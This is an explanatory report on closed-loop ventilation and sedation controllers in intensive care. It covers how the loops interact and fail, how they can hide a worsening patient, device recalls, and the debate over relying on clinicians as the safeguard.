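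None of the marketed products described here controls both ventilation and sedation. INTELLiVENT-ASV, SmartCare/PS and the oxygen controllers adjust only ventilator settings. Even *SOLVe*, with four control loops, has no drug pump. A combined device may be on sale somewhere, but for now a hospital that wanted to automate both would have to pair a commercial ventilator with an experimental sedation controller. Both devices would affect the patient's breathing, because propofol and remifentanil suppress the spontaneous breaths that INTELLiVENT-ASV uses to set its support.

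## How the loops interact, fail and can hide a worsening patient

Closed-loop sedation and closed-loop ventilation would affect each other even if the machines were not connected, because both act on the same patient. Propofol weakens the drive to breathe, so carbon dioxide rises and the ventilator gives more support. Larger breaths and higher pressures can be uncomfortable, and if the patient coughs or strains against the tube, the BIS reading rises and the sedation controller gives more propofol.

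INTELLiVENT-ASV may at first respond to the extra propofol in the wrong direction. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV HAMILTON-C6* (2024), the software lowers the minute volume if patients who are triggering their own breaths breathe too slowly. If propofol slowed the breathing, the patient gets less help when they need more. The software goes back to controlling EtCO2 only once carbon dioxide has risen far enough or the machine has delivered enough breaths itself.

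Something similar already happens in ordinary care, where a nurse adjusts the sedative by hand. But a nurse can also give a painkiller or change the ventilator settings, whereas a BIS-guided pump can only change the propofol dose.

### How two stable loops can go wrong together

Two controllers can push each other's treatment up while both keep their readings on target. Suppose a painful wound means that a patient needs 20% more propofol. The ventilator compensates for the weaker breathing, and the discomfort of the extra support raises the propofol requirement by another 10%, half of the original increase. That leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, until the total increase is 40%. If a fraction *L* of each increase comes back in the next round, an initial increase *D* grows to

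*D* / (1 − *L*).

With *L* at 0.8, the final increase is five times the initial one. With *L* at 1 or more, the treatment keeps rising until the pump or the ventilator reaches a limit. In the milder cases the displays look normal, with BIS at 50 and EtCO2 at 40 mmHg, but the patient is receiving more drug and more pressure than the wound alone required. Pain relief might break the cycle, but neither controller can give it.

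Oscillation is a different problem, and it can arise even when the coupling is fairly weak. Imagine two hasty controllers that both overcorrect, so that an error of 10 becomes −6 after one adjustment, then 3.6, then −2.2. On its own, each loop settles. Now let each correction also disturb the other reading:

new BIS error = −0.6 × BIS error + 0.5 × CO2 error

new CO2 error = 0.5 × BIS error − 0.6 × CO2 error

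The numbers are invented, and a positive error means that the reading is above its target.

| Adjustments made | BIS error, sedation loop alone | BIS error, both loops | CO2 error, both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | −6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.1 | −6 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 7.3 | −7.3 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −8.1 | 8.1 |

With both loops running, the swings grow by about 10% at each adjustment. The patient alternates between being too deeply sedated with high carbon dioxide and too lightly sedated with low carbon dioxide. In this example, making every adjustment a quarter of the size stops the swings, because each controller then leaves 60% of its own error in place and passes only an eighth of that error to the other loop. However, the smaller adjustments correct everything else more slowly.

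INTELLiVENT-ASV has an alarm for large swings in PEEP or minute volume. *INTELLiVENT-ASV alarm troubleshooting* (Paetzold and Karjaghli, 2019) lists it as medium priority, and the 2024 manual lists it as high priority. The manual's instructions are to check the patient and switch the affected control to manual, which would also stop the ventilator from contributing to an oscillation between two machines.

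Few experiments have tested any of this. The research system *SOLVe* ran several ventilation controllers together in three animals with induced ARDS. It kept every target in range more than 75% of the time, even though the investigators provoked disconnections and changes of position. That is encouraging, but the loops were designed as one system, and none gave a sedative. Even a single loop can behave differently in a living body than in a simulation. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, 90% of computer simulations were within 5 mmHg of the target after four simulated minutes. In pigs on norepinephrine, the same type of controller was on target only 57% of the time and never settled, although concurrent surgery on the animals may have been partly responsible.

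The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess how loops that may run together interact, giving the example of a blood-pressure drug combined with a sedative. A hospital that buys its ventilator from one company and its pump from another may find that nobody has assessed how the two interact. Simpler devices can also interact. An FDA alert describes a device that adds nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels in the lungs, to a patient's breathing gas. When staff used it with a particular jet ventilator at certain settings, the measured dose fluctuated, differing from the set dose by more than 20%.

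### What a clinician would see when a loop fails

At the bedside, it is more useful to classify failures by what a clinician would see than by which component broke, as engineers usually do. What the clinician sees determines whether anyone can step in.

| Failure | What the clinician sees | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor loss | No reading, or a poor signal-quality indicator | Alarm, and automatic control stops |
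| Plausible but wrong reading | A normal display | None |
| Target wrong for this patient | A reading on target in a patient who is doing badly | None |
| Actuator at its limit | A setting stuck at its maximum while the reading drifts | Often a low-priority alarm |
| Lost communication | A dose or display that stops updating | Depends on the device |
| Mode confusion | A control that staff wrongly believe to be automatic, or manual | A symbol, sometimes with no alarm |

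Sensor loss is the easiest failure to notice and is also common. Felippe and colleagues describe an early blood-pressure controller that users had to interrupt in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the cuff readings. They accept that a controller can keep using the last good value during a very short gap, but consider this hazardous during a long one, when the old value makes the loop look stable.

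A plausible wrong reading gives no such clue. Mucus or condensation in the carbon dioxide sensor's adapter can distort the EtCO2 reading. If the reading is too high, the ventilator removes too much carbon dioxide, and the blood can become severely alkaline. Hamilton Medical relies partly on routine blood samples to catch this. Based on bench testing, it estimates the chance of harm at one in a million patients. That figure deserves some caution because a bench test can't establish how often mucus collects on a sensor in a busy unit.

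A single touch on the screen can set the wrong target. When staff start ventilation from standby, they can choose "Last patient", which restores the previous height, sex, alarm limits and control settings. This saves time when the same patient's treatment resumes after a pause, but if a different patient is now in the bed, the ventilator will accurately follow settings meant for the previous one.

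Once a controller reaches its limit, it cannot increase treatment any further. INTELLiVENT-ASV signals this with a low-priority alarm, "Oxygenation controller at limit", which covers both PEEP and FiO2. Low priority makes sense when PEEP reaches its default ceiling, but it makes less sense when the patient is already breathing pure oxygen.

The limit can also cause trouble after the original problem has passed. Suppose the sedation controller in the earlier worked example, which has an integral constant of 0.02, runs the pump at its maximum for ten minutes while BIS stays 10 points too high. The integral term grows by 10 × 10 × 0.02 = 2.0 µg/ml. When the painful procedure ends and BIS returns to target, the term still adds that 2.0 µg/ml, and it shrinks only once BIS has been too low for a while. Engineers call this integral windup. Designers can prevent it by freezing the integral term whenever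 the pump is at its limit.

An infusion pump that loses communication with its controller can keep running on an old instruction. Felippe and colleagues found two studies that documented communication failures between the two devices.

Mode confusion can start with an interruption. If a nurse begins setting up INTELLiVENT-ASV and is called away, the settings window closes after one minute and the ventilator stays in its previous mode. One of the product's remaining risks, according to Hamilton Medical, is that users may wrongly believe the controls are automatic. The company uses coloured, rotating symbols to show which controls are running.

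### One bad reading, several lost protections

A single faulty sensor can make both a controller and an alarm fail, which engineers call common-cause failure. On INTELLiVENT-ASV, the SpO2 reading drives the oxygen control, the emergency jump to pure oxygen and the low-saturation alarm. If a sensor is wrong 1% of the time, a controller and alarm that share it are wrong together 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% if each had its own independent sensor. A signal-quality indicator doesn't remove the problem, because SpO2 can be wrong even when the indicator is good, according to the manual.

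Pulse oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, because the pigment absorbs some of the sensor's light. The error varies between devices and patients. If the reading is four points too high, a controller set to 94% holds the patient's true saturation at 90%, and an alarm set at 90% does not sound until the true saturation falls below 86%.

Nurses use the same oximeters, so manual care has this problem too, but precise control could make it worse. Staff who leave a patient's saturation a little above target, out of caution or lack of time, unintentionally provide a margin of safety in case the oximeter reads too high. A controller that steadily lowers FiO2 until the reading is in range removes that margin.

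A second oximeter on the patient's other hand would reveal a loose clip but not this error, because the skin is the same. A blood sample would detect it. Hamilton Medical tells staff not to use automatic oxygen and PEEP control if the oximeter and the blood sample differ by more than five points. For smaller gaps, staff can shift the SpO2 target, and they should also check the alarm limit. A hospital that relies on this correction needs to take blood samples soon after automatic control starts, particularly in patients with darker skin.

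### Hidden deterioration

Even a loop with accurate sensors and no faults can hide that a patient is getting worse. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA warns that a device can stabilise a measurement through automatic changes in treatment "that could go unnoticed by the user". Without the device, a clinician might have recognised the decline from an alarm or from having to change the dose. Automation can remove both warnings. The second is easy to overlook, but a nurse who has to raise the oxygen for the third time in a night learns from doing so that the patient may be getting worse.

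In an example with invented figures, a patient with pneumonia is on a controller that adjusts only oxygen. The target saturation is 92–96%, and the low-saturation alarm is set at 90%. The infection spreads overnight.

| Time | SpO2 | FiO2 | SpO2/FiO2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm | 94% | 0.35 | 269 |
| Midnight | 94% | 0.40 | 235 |
| 2 am | 94% | 0.50 | 188 |
| 4 am | 94% | 0.65 | 145 |
| 6 am | 94% | 0.80 | 118 |

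The saturation alarm never sounds because the saturation never changes. The ratio in the last column, SpO2 divided by FiO2, shows how well the lungs are transferring oxygen, and it has fallen by more than half. In ARDS, doctors class a ratio of 236 to 315 as mild and one of 148 or less as severe. The patient has also lost most of their reserve, since the controller could have nearly tripled FiO2 at 10 pm but can raise it by only a quarter at 6 am. If the decline continues, SpO2 will start to fall once FiO2 reaches 1.0, so the first saturation alarm will sound when the controller can no longer increase the oxygen.

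With FiO2 fixed at 0.35, the drop in saturation during the night would have set off the alarm, but the patient would have been short of oxygen until someone came. The controller's compensation benefited the patient by preventing that shortage. It also gives staff hours to find and treat the cause, though the extra time helps the patient only if staff use it.

An alarm on the amount of support the machine gives would alert staff. INTELLiVENT-ASV has an "Oxygen alert", which staff can set anywhere from 40% to 100% oxygen or switch off. Set at 60%, it would sound at about 3:20 am if FiO2 rose steadily between the times in the table. An alarm for a 25% fall in the SpO2/FiO2 ratio would sound at about 1:20 am, when the ratio reached 201. The ratio alarm sounds earlier because it measures change from the patient's starting point. A fixed limit such as 60% is a poor fit for a patient who starts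 at 55% oxygen, since a small rise would set it off. However, the ratio means little at saturations above about 97%, where extra oxygen barely changes the SpO2 reading.

Alarms on effort could also add to the number of false alarms. A brief drop in saturation after suctioning can send INTELLiVENT-ASV's FiO2 to 1.0, and at 5% a minute it takes 18 minutes to return to 0.40. Requiring the change to last 30 minutes before the alarm sounds would screen out most of these episodes. It would delay the ratio alarm in the example to 1:50 am, still more than four hours before FiO2 reached 0.80.

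The same thing can happen in the other loops. If a clot blocks blood flow to part of the lung, minute volume may climb while EtCO2 stays at 40 mmHg. A patient whose brain function is declining needs less propofol to stay at a BIS of 50, so the controller reduces the dose, and that reduction can be the warning sign while the displayed BIS looks unchanged. Two loops together can hide more than either alone. Faster breathing and restlessness are early signs of failing lungs, and a sedation controller may suppress both while the oxygen controller keeps SpO2 normal.

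An illness can change the dose an automated device delivers while the variable it controls stays acceptable, as a case from another field shows. *Closed‐loop insulin delivery in end‐of‐life care* describes a woman in hospital whose insulin pump adjusted itself to her blood sugar. After two days she developed pneumonia, and the pump's insulin delivery rose notably. Her glucose stayed within a fairly broad range for 70.5% of the time. She died several days later, and the investigators judged her death unrelated to the device. Her doctors knew about the pneumonia and were treating it, so the case does not show that automation delayed her diagnosis or treatment.

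The information is seldom hidden. FiO2 is on the ventilator's screen, and INTELLiVENT-ASV can plot its own oxygen and PEEP settings over up to 72 hours. A nurse who charts FiO2 every hour would have five or six chances to notice the rise before 4 am. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* raises the concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security. If so, they might check only that SpO2 is normal.

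### Fallback modes and handing back control

When a device detects a fault, the simplest fallback until staff arrive is to keep the last setting. This works well if the patient was stable, but badly if the setting was already wrong or the patient is changing quickly. When INTELLiVENT-ASV freezes FiO2 and PEEP because it has no SpO2 signal, the automatic jump to pure oxygen also stops working. If a patient gets worse while FiO2 is frozen at 0.30, they depend entirely on staff answering the alarm.

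The rule for minute volume is more cautious. If the carbon dioxide signal fails while the setting is below 100%, the ventilator raises the setting to 100%. If the software was weaning a 70 kg patient at 70%, minute volume would rise from 4.9 to 7 litres a minute. That may be more than the patient needs and may set weaning back, but it guards against too little ventilation, which is usually the greater danger.

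A sedation pump has no equally obvious safe setting. Stopping propofol might let a patient wake and pull out the breathing tube, while continuing it might deepen the sedation of someone whose blood pressure is falling. When two machines are linked, the designer must also decide what one loop does if the other fails. If the ventilator freezes, a propofol controller that carries on as usual may suppress the patient's breathing when the ventilator can no longer adjust to it. Capping the propofol dose until a clinician has checked both machines seems safer, though the machines would need to exchange fault signals.

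When automatic control stops, the FDA recommends that the device show the person taking over why it stopped, how to fix the problem, how much drug it has given and how the vital signs have changed. Without that history, a nurse might see an FiO2 of 0.80 and assume it had been at that level all day. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff for the treatment they gave in the meantime, so that it does not exceed a safe total dose. The FDA also recommends that designers allow for the user's reaction time.

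Once the sensor signal is reliable again, the alarm resets and INTELLiVENT-ASV resumes automatic control without anyone's help. Nurses therefore do not have to go to the bedside for every loose sensor clip. But a nurse who arrives late may find a normal screen, and would have to check the alarm record to learn that the controls were frozen for a time.

### What the public record contains

Few public incident reports concern closed-loop ventilation itself, and there appear to be none on closed-loop sedation in intensive care, which is still experimental. The clearest is Dräger's *Important Safety Notice!* (2021), about two of its ventilators that run SmartCare/PS. SmartCare/PS is designed to pause weaning after a leak or disconnection, but a software error sometimes prevented it from detecting that the problem was over, so it remained suspended. A symbol showed the suspension, but no alarm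 sounded. Messages such as "SC: SBT successful", meaning that the patient had passed a breathing trial, could stay on the screen. Staff had to disconnect the patient and restart the ventilator to restore the function.

The patients kept receiving their last level of pressure support, other alarms worked, and the company reported no risk to anyone. Dräger's *Amendment to Important Safety Notice!* (2021) reports four complaints, or 5 per 1,000 ventilators per year, which implies about 800 ventilator-years of use. Four is probably an undercount, since users can easily miss a fault that causes no alarm.

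The notices also cover sudden restarts, which stopped ventilation for about eight seconds and left the main display blank or restarting for about a minute. Dräger had received 13 complaints and found that this fault occurred only when carbon dioxide monitoring was on. SmartCare/PS needs that monitoring, so an intensive care unit that turned it on to use automatic weaning also exposed its patients to the fault. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Babylog VN600 Ventilator* (2021) attributes the problems to software design.

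More serious recalls concern basic functions of ventilators that can also run closed-loop modes. FDA's *Ventilator Software Correction* describes a 2024 fault in the HAMILTON-C6. If a sensor error occurred while staff had disconnected a patient for suctioning, the machine entered "sensor fail mode" and might not restart ventilation after they reconnected the patient. The agency lists one report of an injury and one of a death. Confirming any setting, even without changing it, would restart the breaths. According to MedTech Dive, the recall could affect 68 devices, and Hamilton said the problem might last until the user understood it. INTELLiVENT-ASV did not cause this fault, but the case shows that a ventilator can fail to leave its fallback state and that the safeguard can depend on a clinician knowing an unusual remedy.

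Another recall, described in FDA's *Hamilton Medical Inc. Recalls HAMILTON-C1, C2, C3, T1 Ventilators for Software Issues*, covers machines that could stop without notice after more than 91 days without a restart. The recall followed 80 complaints, with no reported injuries.

Clinical trials provide little of the missing evidence. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*, a systematic review of 51 randomised trials, found that the trials seldom reported adverse events. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

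Hidden deterioration is especially unlikely to appear in incident databases. The ventilator has worked as designed, so staff have no malfunction to report and will record worsening pneumonia in the patient's notes. INTELLiVENT-ASV's log holds at least ten days of breath-by-breath data, including SpO2, FiO2 and PEEP. To find such cases, a hospital could search the log for long rises in FiO2 at a steady SpO2, then check the patient's notes to see when somebody first responded.

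## Three positions on relying on clinicians as the safeguard

Most of the failures described so far would do little harm if someone noticed them early, but people disagree about how much a machine's safety should depend on clinicians noticing. One view is that a clinician must always supervise the machine and be able to override it. Critics reply that relying on clinicians to rescue a failing machine is weak protection and may even make things worse. Others would let the machine act alone within fixed limits, while people set the goals and handle defined exceptions. Some authors hold parts of more than one view. Much of the debate is about medical AI in general, particularly diagnostic software, and only part of it applies to ventilators and sedation pumps.

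### A clinician must always be able to take over

In their review of blood-pressure controllers, Felippe and colleagues write that human supervision "remains essential across current platforms". The best reason is that a controller measures very little. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses an oximeter, a carbon dioxide sensor, and the flow and pressure of the gas. A nurse can also see that the patient is grey and sweating, hear mucus in the tube, and ask whether anything hurts.

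*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* reports that a catheter lying against the wall of an artery gives a weakened signal, and that often only an experienced clinician recognises that the waveform looks wrong. Distortion that makes the pressure read too high seems to be common. A study cited in the paper found it in 30.7% of heart and blood-vessel surgery patients, with systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) overestimated by 28.5 mmHg on average. A true pressure of 80 would then read as almost 110, and a controller would cut back the drug that was keeping the patient's pressure up. A clinician who noticed cold hands and very little urine might doubt the reading, but clinicians also miss such errors. The paper mentions a patient whose organs failed after low blood pressure went unrecognised because a pressure sensor was at the wrong height.

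Patients also differ in ways that designers can't fully anticipate. Someone rescued from a fire may have carbon monoxide in the blood, which makes an ordinary pulse oximeter read too high. A doctor who knows about the fire will distrust a reading of 97%, but an oxygen controller will lower FiO2 in response to it. For *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units and interviewed the units' senior staff. One head nurse compared guidelines to crash barriers, which protect staff but must leave them room to improvise. The researchers concluded that too much standardisation would make it harder for a unit to react when patients, staffing or equipment change quickly.

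Another argument for relying on clinicians is that someone has to answer for a treatment that goes wrong and explain it to the family, which a ventilator can't do. *Flight rules for clinical AI* compares the software to a copilot and the clinician to the "pilot-in-command", who remains accountable for the overall judgement. Doctors seem to agree. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. However, the survey asked physicians about their own authority and didn't measure whether keeping it makes patients safer.

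The strictest version of this view is that a clinician should approve every change. IntelliLung, a ventilation project funded by the European Union, works this way. In *IntelliLung*, Huhle, Koch and colleagues describe software that turns data from bedside monitors into an hourly picture of the patient, then recommends a ventilator mode and a coordinated set of adjustments. They call the system "strictly" advisory, and a clinician accepts or rejects each suggestion. Their demonstration replays realistic patient histories, so it shows how the software behaves but not whether patients do better.

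Approval is practical at that pace, but it would not be for INTELLiVENT-ASV, which can raise FiO2 every 30 seconds and could therefore need approval 120 times an hour. Even less frequent advice can go unanswered. In *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, clinicians followed 88% of an advisory system's recommendations. After another 9%, nobody changed the ventilator within two hours, and the investigators think staff may not have noticed some of these recommendations. The remaining 3% counted as changes against the advice, but often staff had changed only one of several recommended settings, sometimes in the recommended direction. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many bad recommendations the clinicians stopped.

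Some supporters of oversight accept that a clinician's presence is not enough. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who list four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A nurse beside an INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilator can clearly intervene, since any of its controls can go back to manual immediately. Time is harder to guarantee when the nurse has a second patient. Authority depends on the hospital. For example, a nurse may be allowed to switch off the oxygen control but not to change a target that a physician has set.

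### Why counting on rescue may fail

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against relying on people to step in when automation fails. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators usually have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but automation takes away much of what they need to do either.

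Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has spent months watching the system may have become a novice again. A nurse might then give too much propofol, then too little, and be unable to tell whether the patient or the dosing caused the swings. Clinicians also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work.

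Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A nurse who hurries over from another bed doesn't have that time, and can either act quickly on very little information or first work out what the machine has been doing all night.

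Bainbridge, citing experiments on attention, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring people to keep a log doesn't solve this, because they "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Hourly charting of FiO2 may therefore protect patients from hidden deterioration less than it appears to.

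Even a fully attentive clinician cannot check a controller's decisions one by one, because hospitals install controllers to weigh more measurements, more often, than a person can. The clinician can only judge whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. But if hospitals automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the clinician and the controller disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

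Forty years before the FDA warned about hidden deterioration, she also wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. She proposed that the automatic system itself watch for unusual changes, as an alarm on rising FiO2 does, and that it fail in an obvious way.

An intensive care unit differs from a control room in ways that weaken parts of this argument. Nurses wash, turn and suction their patients, so they look closely at them even when they aren't checking the machine. They can also check a controller's decisions against independent evidence such as a blood sample. They still practise manual control if the unit automates only some beds, but would lose that practice if it automated nearly all of them. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected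 to have. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It relied on published cases, so it could not determine how widespread the problems were.

Recent critics of "clinician in the loop" apply similar reasoning to medical AI. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying too much on vigilance and suggest designs that would support it better. The law professor Nicholson Price goes further in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), where he argues that physicians are poorly prepared for the burden of ensuring that a system works for the patient in front of them. He gave three reasons in an interview with Michigan Law: physicians lack the time to double-check, they come to defer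 to a machine that is usually right, and many trained before physicians were taught to look for an algorithm's errors.

Most of these examples come from diagnosis, where a doctor receives each result and has to act on it. A closed loop requires less attention than that, but the effect of a wrong ventilator setting may show within minutes, whereas a missed tumour may not show for years. The critics' point about limited time applies well to intensive care, but their evidence on how often doctors catch wrong diagnoses is a poor guide to how often nurses would catch a faulty ventilator.

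A further objection, made by Toro-Tobon (2026) in *Clinician in the loop*, is that relying on clinicians as the safeguard shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In his example, software flags a thyroid lump as suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Following the software may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it takes extra work and leaves the doctor liable if the software was right. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a blog post by the consultancy Hardian Health, calls the practice a crutch that lets manufacturers move risk onto users.

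If that is right, expecting clinicians to catch a machine's faults could make the machine worse, because its designers would have less reason to fix them. The incentive is plausible, but these authors argue for it without measuring it. As described earlier, Hamilton Medical does rely on routine blood samples to catch some errors in the carbon dioxide reading. This is weak evidence of the incentive, since the company might not have found a better solution even if it couldn't rely on the samples.

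### Places with no skilled clinician

Some places have no clinician who can catch a system's mistakes. Price gives the example of a tool that does an eye specialist's work but needs an eye specialist to check its answers, which makes it useless in places without one. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his proposal that, for now, regulators and hospitals should give clinicians clear and limited roles. In the longer term, he also wants developers to test how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with little medical expertise can use them, and experts to audit random samples afterwards.

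Military researchers describe a more urgent version of the problem. *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* cites the war in Ukraine, where neither side can safely evacuate the wounded by air. Casualties in such wars may stay near the place of injury for longer, and many may need treatment at once. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* describes software that coordinates two automated treatment systems when caregivers might be overwhelmed, a job a person would otherwise do. The blood-pressure paper also lists ambulances, Antarctic stations and long space missions as settings where the problem arises.

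A milder form of the same argument is based on staff shortages in ordinary hospitals. *A Comparative Data-Based Modeling Study on Respiratory CO2 Gas Exchange* presents autonomous ventilators as a way to cope with too few respiratory experts. Schultz, Saihi and colleagues (2023), in *Geo–economic variations in care for invasively ventilated patients*, hope that closed-loop ventilation will reduce workload in middle-income countries.

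This is a strong argument for building machines that stay safe without a clinician stepping in, but it does not settle what a well-staffed unit should do, because patients there have a better alternative to the machine. A wounded soldier may have a choice between an imperfect machine and almost no treatment, so a machine that sometimes fails can still be much better. An intensive care patient already has a nurse, so the same failure rate might be unacceptable if the nurse could easily have prevented half of the failures.

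### Fixed limits, with people for the exceptions

*The ventilator of the future* (2024) proposes a "semi-closed" form of closed-loop ventilation for patients with life-threatening lung failure. Clinicians would set an operating range for each important measurement, and the ventilator would adjust itself to keep the patient within those ranges. It would correct small, passing changes on its own, but alert the caregiver, wherever they were, when a trend suggested serious trouble ahead. The article acknowledges that this is a wish list, with no detailed plan for building such a machine at an acceptable cost.

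*Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that advisory systems leave too much room for doctors to differ. It proposes closed-loop systems supervised by physicians, who would be most directly involved with the most severe or unusual patients. One of its authors had received research equipment and funding from Dräger and Hamilton Medical, which sell closed-loop ventilators.

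Bainbridge's paper bases the choice of which jobs to leave to people on how fast a failure does harm. If a failure does harm within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. By this rule, the ventilator should handle a sudden spike in airway pressure, which it can release at once, while a person can handle a slow overnight rise in FiO2, provided that something alerts them.

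A hard limit is not always the safe choice, and it works best where the main danger is overtreatment. A cap on FiO2 could leave a patient with worsening pneumonia short of oxygen until somebody came, whereas with an alert instead of a cap, FiO2 could keep rising in the meantime. A hard cap suits propofol better, because too much can dangerously lower blood pressure, while too little usually leaves time to respond, unless the patient is paralysed and may be awake.

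People can also set limits badly. Schultz and colleagues warn that a closed-loop ventilator may choose unsafe settings if its limits are too wide, and that badly set alarms may let a patient's oxygen or carbon dioxide get worse. A study cited in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* found errors in 60% of infusions from pumps with built-in dose limits, including cases where staff bypassed or overrode the limits. Most of the errors did no harm. Still, fixed limits change the clinician's job without removing the chance of human error, and a mistake in a limit can last for days until someone reviews it.

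Bienefeld and colleagues drew on an earlier study in which 19 data scientists and 61 intensive care nurses and physicians chose a preferred level of automation for each task. Participants favoured a high level for monitoring patient data and only partial automation for prescribing and treatment. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* reports that they preferred help over full automation for four of six tasks, and that the data scientists made this conditional on the system being transparent and predictable. Supervised automation nearly reverses the division of work they favoured, because the machine treats the patient and the clinician monitors the machine. These preferences do not show which arrangement is safer, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that monitoring is the job people do worst.

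### Does anyone want clinicians out of the unit?

No one cited here proposes removing clinicians from a staffed intensive care unit, and no organised group appears to. In the most automated experiment, *Fully automated life support* (Klingert, Peter and colleagues, 2018), five automated systems controlled fluids, blood sugar, calcium, blood acidity and EtCO2 in three healthy, anaesthetised pigs for 72 hours each. Nobody adjusted these treatments during that time, and EtCO2 was within its normal range in 98% of measurements. People still turned the pigs and cleared their airways. The investigators want automation to give caregivers more time to think about targets and the overall picture, and they expect human knowledge to remain important when a patient changes quickly or equipment fails.

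The closest thing to an argument for removing clinicians from oversight comes from general medicine. According to EMARKETER, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make diagnosis and treatment worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. Some evidence from written reasoning tasks supports this. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can beat people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but that these tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. The tasks also do not involve physical problems such as a loose sensor or a blocked tube.

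*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* predicts that the need for oversight will change as the technology matures. It compares medical controllers with self-driving cars, which first had a driver ready at the wheel, then a remote operator, and now sometimes neither. The paper's own proposal still includes human supervision and override. The current disagreement is about what clinicians in the unit should be responsible for, and whether a manufacturer may rely on them as a safeguard.

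### When oversight lowers harm

The disagreement becomes clearer with a simple test. The earlier formula compared clinicians with automatic safeguards. This one takes a machine with those safeguards already in place and asks whether adding clinician oversight makes patients safer. It does when

*F* × *D* × *H* > *U* × *h*.

*F* is the number of serious faults that get past the automatic safeguards, *D* is the share that clinicians catch in time, and *H* is the chance that an uncaught fault harms the patient. The left side is the harm that oversight prevents. *U* is the number of unneeded interventions, such as switching off automatic oxygen control when it was working properly, and *h* is the chance that each one harms the patient. The right side is the harm that oversight causes.

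The numbers below are invented and apply to 1,000 patient-days. *H* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.005 throughout.

| Situation | *F* | *D* | *U* | Harms prevented | Harms caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians catch most faults | 10 | 0.6 | 200 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 fewer |
| Clinicians catch few faults | 10 | 0.3 | 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 more |
| Few caught, but fewer unneeded interventions | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.65 fewer |
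| Most caught, but a more reliable machine | 5 | 0.6 | 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 more |

With *F* at 10 and *U* at 200, oversight breaks even when *D* is one third. Those who insist on supervision expect *D* to be well above that, because a person at the bedside can notice things that no sensor measures. Bainbridge's argument implies that *D* may be lower and will fall further as machines improve, since staff will have less practice and less reason to look. In the last row, oversight already causes more harm than it prevents, even with *D* held at 0.6. If *D* fell to 0.3, oversight would prevent only 0.45 harms while still causing 1.0.

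*D* also depends on how quickly a fault does harm. Clinicians have a fair chance of catching a fault that takes six hours to injure a patient, but almost no chance of catching one that takes thirty seconds. An average over all faults could hide this difference, so a hospital might benefit from counting fast and slow faults separately.

*U* gets less attention than it deserves. In the example, 200 unneeded interventions are one every five days for each patient, and only one in 200 does harm, yet that harm can cancel out the benefit of catching three faults in ten. Distrust could push *U* much higher. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Calling people only for defined exceptions should lower *U*, as in the third row, but it may also lower *D*, because nobody can define every exception in advance. In that row,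 though, clinicians need to catch only one fault in twelve for oversight to break even.

People may also disagree about how to weigh the harms. The table counts them equally, but an uncaught fault might kill a patient, while an unneeded intervention might delay weaning by a day. If each harm from a fault counted five times as much, oversight would be worthwhile in every row. The inequality also doesn't include accountability. Someone could accept that oversight prevents no harm and still insist that a person be answerable for the treatment.

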